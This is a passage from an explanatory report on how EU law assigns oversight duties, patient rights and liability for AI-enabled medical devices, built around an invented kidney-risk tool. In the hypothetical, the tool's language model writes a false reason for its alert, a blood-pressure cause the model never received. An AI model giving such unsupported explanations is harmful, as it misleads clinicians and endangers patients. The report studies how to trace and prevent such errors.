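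The duty on automation bias is also weak. A developer has to help overseers "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness did not prevent the errors in the trial with trained physicians. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility unevenly and, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the kidney tool's developer can put a warning on the screen but has no control over the length of a surgeon's shift.

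These duties apply only to some medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that most AI devices count as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. Guidance from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group of device regulators, confirms that this includes every device in class IIa or above but excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the device law's in-house exemption. If the invented hospital had built the kidney tool itself under that exemption, its surgeons could face the same misleading sentence without the protection of these three articles.

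### The delay to 2028 and the dispute behind it

The duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Existing products may have longer to comply. A system already on the market by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could launch the hypothetical kidney tool in July 2028 and keep selling the same design for years. Adding an LLM to write the explanations would probably count as a significant change, but it's less clear whether updating an existing one would.

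Besides a delay, industry groups such as MedTech Europe wanted developers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed an amendment to allow this. The groups' complaint about double regulation is fair. Device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, so a small company could spend months proving much the same thing under two laws.

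In March 2026, while Parliament was considering the change, three academics argued against it in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*. They said that device law doesn't fully address risks such as biased training data, and that moving the AI safeguards into that law would make them depend on future legislation with no guaranteed date. They also pointed out that device law focuses on manufacturers and doesn't place comparable duties on the hospitals that use AI.

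The point about hospitals is the strongest of these. Someone assessing a system before sale can't predict that a ward will start ordering overnight blood tests for everyone, and only the hospital can give its surgeons time to review alerts. The argument for urgency is now somewhat weaker, because the final law kept the safeguards but delayed them.

In a compromise, the European Union kept medical devices under the AI Act's main duties but moved machinery out of them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it can limit many of the developer's duties, including those under Articles 13 and 14, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

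A pending revision of device law could change hospitals' oversight duties. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If the EU did this the way it did for machinery, Article 26 of the Act would no longer apply to the kidney tool, and hospitals would lose their oversight duties unless the new device law included them.

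### Whether the patient can demand an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions, but only when the AI system is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and credit. Most medical devices are high-risk for a different reason, so Article 86 doesn't give patients a right to know why one of these devices flagged them as at risk. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that an AI system is helping to make decisions about them has the same limit. An emergency triage tool could be an exception, because Annex III includes systems that prioritise emergency patients.

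The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also gives people a right to meaningful information about decisions made solely by automated means. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, explains that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR gives no such right. The kidney patient probably couldn't use the GDPR right either, because a surgeon makes the decision. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the person using it relies on it heavily. A patient might therefore have a better claim if the surgeon's review was only a formality.

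### Who answers for a wrong sentence

The invented alert included the false sentence "Risk is raised because low blood pressure during the operation reduced blood flow to the kidneys." If the surgeon believed it and left the patient on vancomycin, and the patient's kidneys failed, the patient could bring a claim against the surgeon, the hospital, the specialist who signed the text, the developer, or all four.

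Court decisions about medical AI are still rare, so in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha looked at 51 US cases about injuries involving software. Patients often struggled to win against developers, partly because they had to identify a specific design flaw and partly because courts hesitated to treat software as a product. For claims against clinicians, courts apply the more familiar test of what a reasonable doctor would have done. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate who will cover the cost of the software's errors before signing a contract, because developers often try to disclaim liability.

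Claims against developers should become easier in the EU. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients injured by defective software that goes on sale after that date can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

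In practice, blame may still fall on the clinician. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and its makers at the person's expense. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts blamed the operators more than the display's designers.

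A surgeon who reads a false explanation is in a similar position, because nothing on the screen shows that the model has no blood-pressure input. The surgeon can still be partly at fault, for example if they ignore a clear sign of kidney failure in the chart.

### What mock jurors think

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with an AI is legally risky. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

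In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care were at less risk of liability than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection.

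A surgeon who knew of these results might follow the kidney tool's advice for self-protection, which is the opposite of what oversight requires. The evidence is limited because participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate as a jury would. The patient was also harmed in every case, so the experiments can't show how many lawsuits doctors avoid by rejecting wrong advice. Still, a hospital that wants surgeons to override bad advice should promise to support those who record a sensible reason for doing so. It should also keep the tool's false-alarm rate on file, since jurors seem to take it into account.

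### Dividing responsibility before anything goes wrong

The fairest starting point is to ask who could most easily have prevented the error. For the sentence about low blood pressure, the answer depends on how it reached the screen:

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The prompt left out the attributions, so the LLM guessed | The developer |
| The hospital switched off the check for unsupported statements | The hospital |
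| A specialist had the attributions but signed without comparing them with the text | The signing specialist |
| The hospital asked a specialist to sign without providing the attributions | The hospital |
| The surgeon acted on the sentence although the anaesthetic record showed normal blood pressure throughout | The surgeon, in part |

A court could divide the blame differently, and more than one row may apply. But agreeing on such a table in advance would still show each person which check they are responsible for. It would also expose gaps, such as attributions that nobody checks because the specialist thinks the software does it and the developer thinks the specialist does.

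A hospital can also take on the developer's duties under the AI Act, because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. A hospital that added its own LLM to a purchased kidney tool might become the provider in this way. The Omnibus requires the original developer to help the new provider with documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless the developer had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components such as an LLM must also agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs.

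### The minimum record

None of this helps if nobody can find out where the sentence came from. The log for measuring review is a start, but tracing a sentence also requires the intermediate steps:

| Saved item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Input values as the model received them, with times | A wrong or outdated value from the chart |
| Estimate, attributions, and versions of the model and threshold | A fault in the prediction or the attribution method |
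| Versions of the feature records and templates | Wording that specialists approved but that is no longer true |
| Full LLM prompt, including any retrieved passages, with the LLM's version and settings | Missing attributions or a misleading instruction |
| The LLM's first draft and every later version | An invention, or an error that polishing introduced |
| Result of each automatic check | A check that failed, or that nobody ran |
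| Who edited or signed the text, and what they could see | A missed error, or a signer without the necessary information |
| Exact text on the surgeon's screen, with the time | A sentence that the display cut short or showed too late |

An investigator can work backwards through these items to find where the false statement first appeared. If the blood-pressure sentence is in the signed text and the LLM's first draft, but the prompt contains the correct attributions and no blood-pressure reading, the LLM must have invented the reason. If the log also shows that the automatic check passed the sentence and that the specialist had the attributions on screen, both missed the error, and the hospital can add the sentence to its test set for each.

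An error can also occur when every step agrees. For example, the sentence "The estimate is higher partly because staff ordered 12 blood tests overnight" might match the draft, the prompt, the attributions and the chart. The investigator would then check the feature record, which requires a review whenever the ward changes its testing routine. If the routine changed in October and the last review was in March, the hospital missed the review, and neither the LLM nor the surgeon caused the error.

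The AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for these records, because patients often bring claims years after an injury. Under the new Product Liability Directive, they generally have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Keeping the log for as long as the medical record would be safer. At 20 kilobytes per explanation, 200 explanations a day would need only about 1.5 gigabytes a year. Saving only the LLM's version number would not be enough, because the supplier may have retired that version by the time anyone asks, and even the same version can write a different sentence the next time.
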